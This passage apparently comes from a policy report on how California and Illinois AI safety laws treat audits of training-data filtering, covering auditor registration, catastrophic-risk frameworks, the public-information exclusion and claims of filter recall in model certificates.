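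An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have let a state commission set minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards. The final law instead requires a state agency to convene working groups that help identify standards, so a standard for filters could still emerge. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit's compliance with such a standard is relevant but not conclusive, much as recall estimates are in court.

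From 2029, a companion law will allow only registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must meet standards of independence and give the client a signed report. In 2020, Grossman and Cormack complained that no recognised body certified review tools or validation protocols for lawyers. California will have official lists of auditors, but it has not yet said what the auditors should measure. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements.

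Illinois makes audits compulsory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. The Illinois requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an annual audit of the developer's compliance with the act and an assessment of its internal controls.

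The act requires each of these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations and uses third parties to assess them, but the developer chooses the mitigations. If a developer committed in its framework to an annual elusion test of its training data, the auditor would presumably have to check that the test took place. If the framework didn't mention filtering, the auditor would have no recall commitment to check.

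The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Most of a web corpus is public, so a model that only repeated a missed page might fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply to a model that combined many scattered pages into expert-level help with a weapon, which the act lists as a catastrophic risk.

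The provision most relevant to the wording of a certificate is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The Illinois General Assembly exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with the results in the model certificate could probably defend a claim of at least 95% recall on the stated corpus, but would have a harder time defending an announcement that it had removed the hazardous knowledge.
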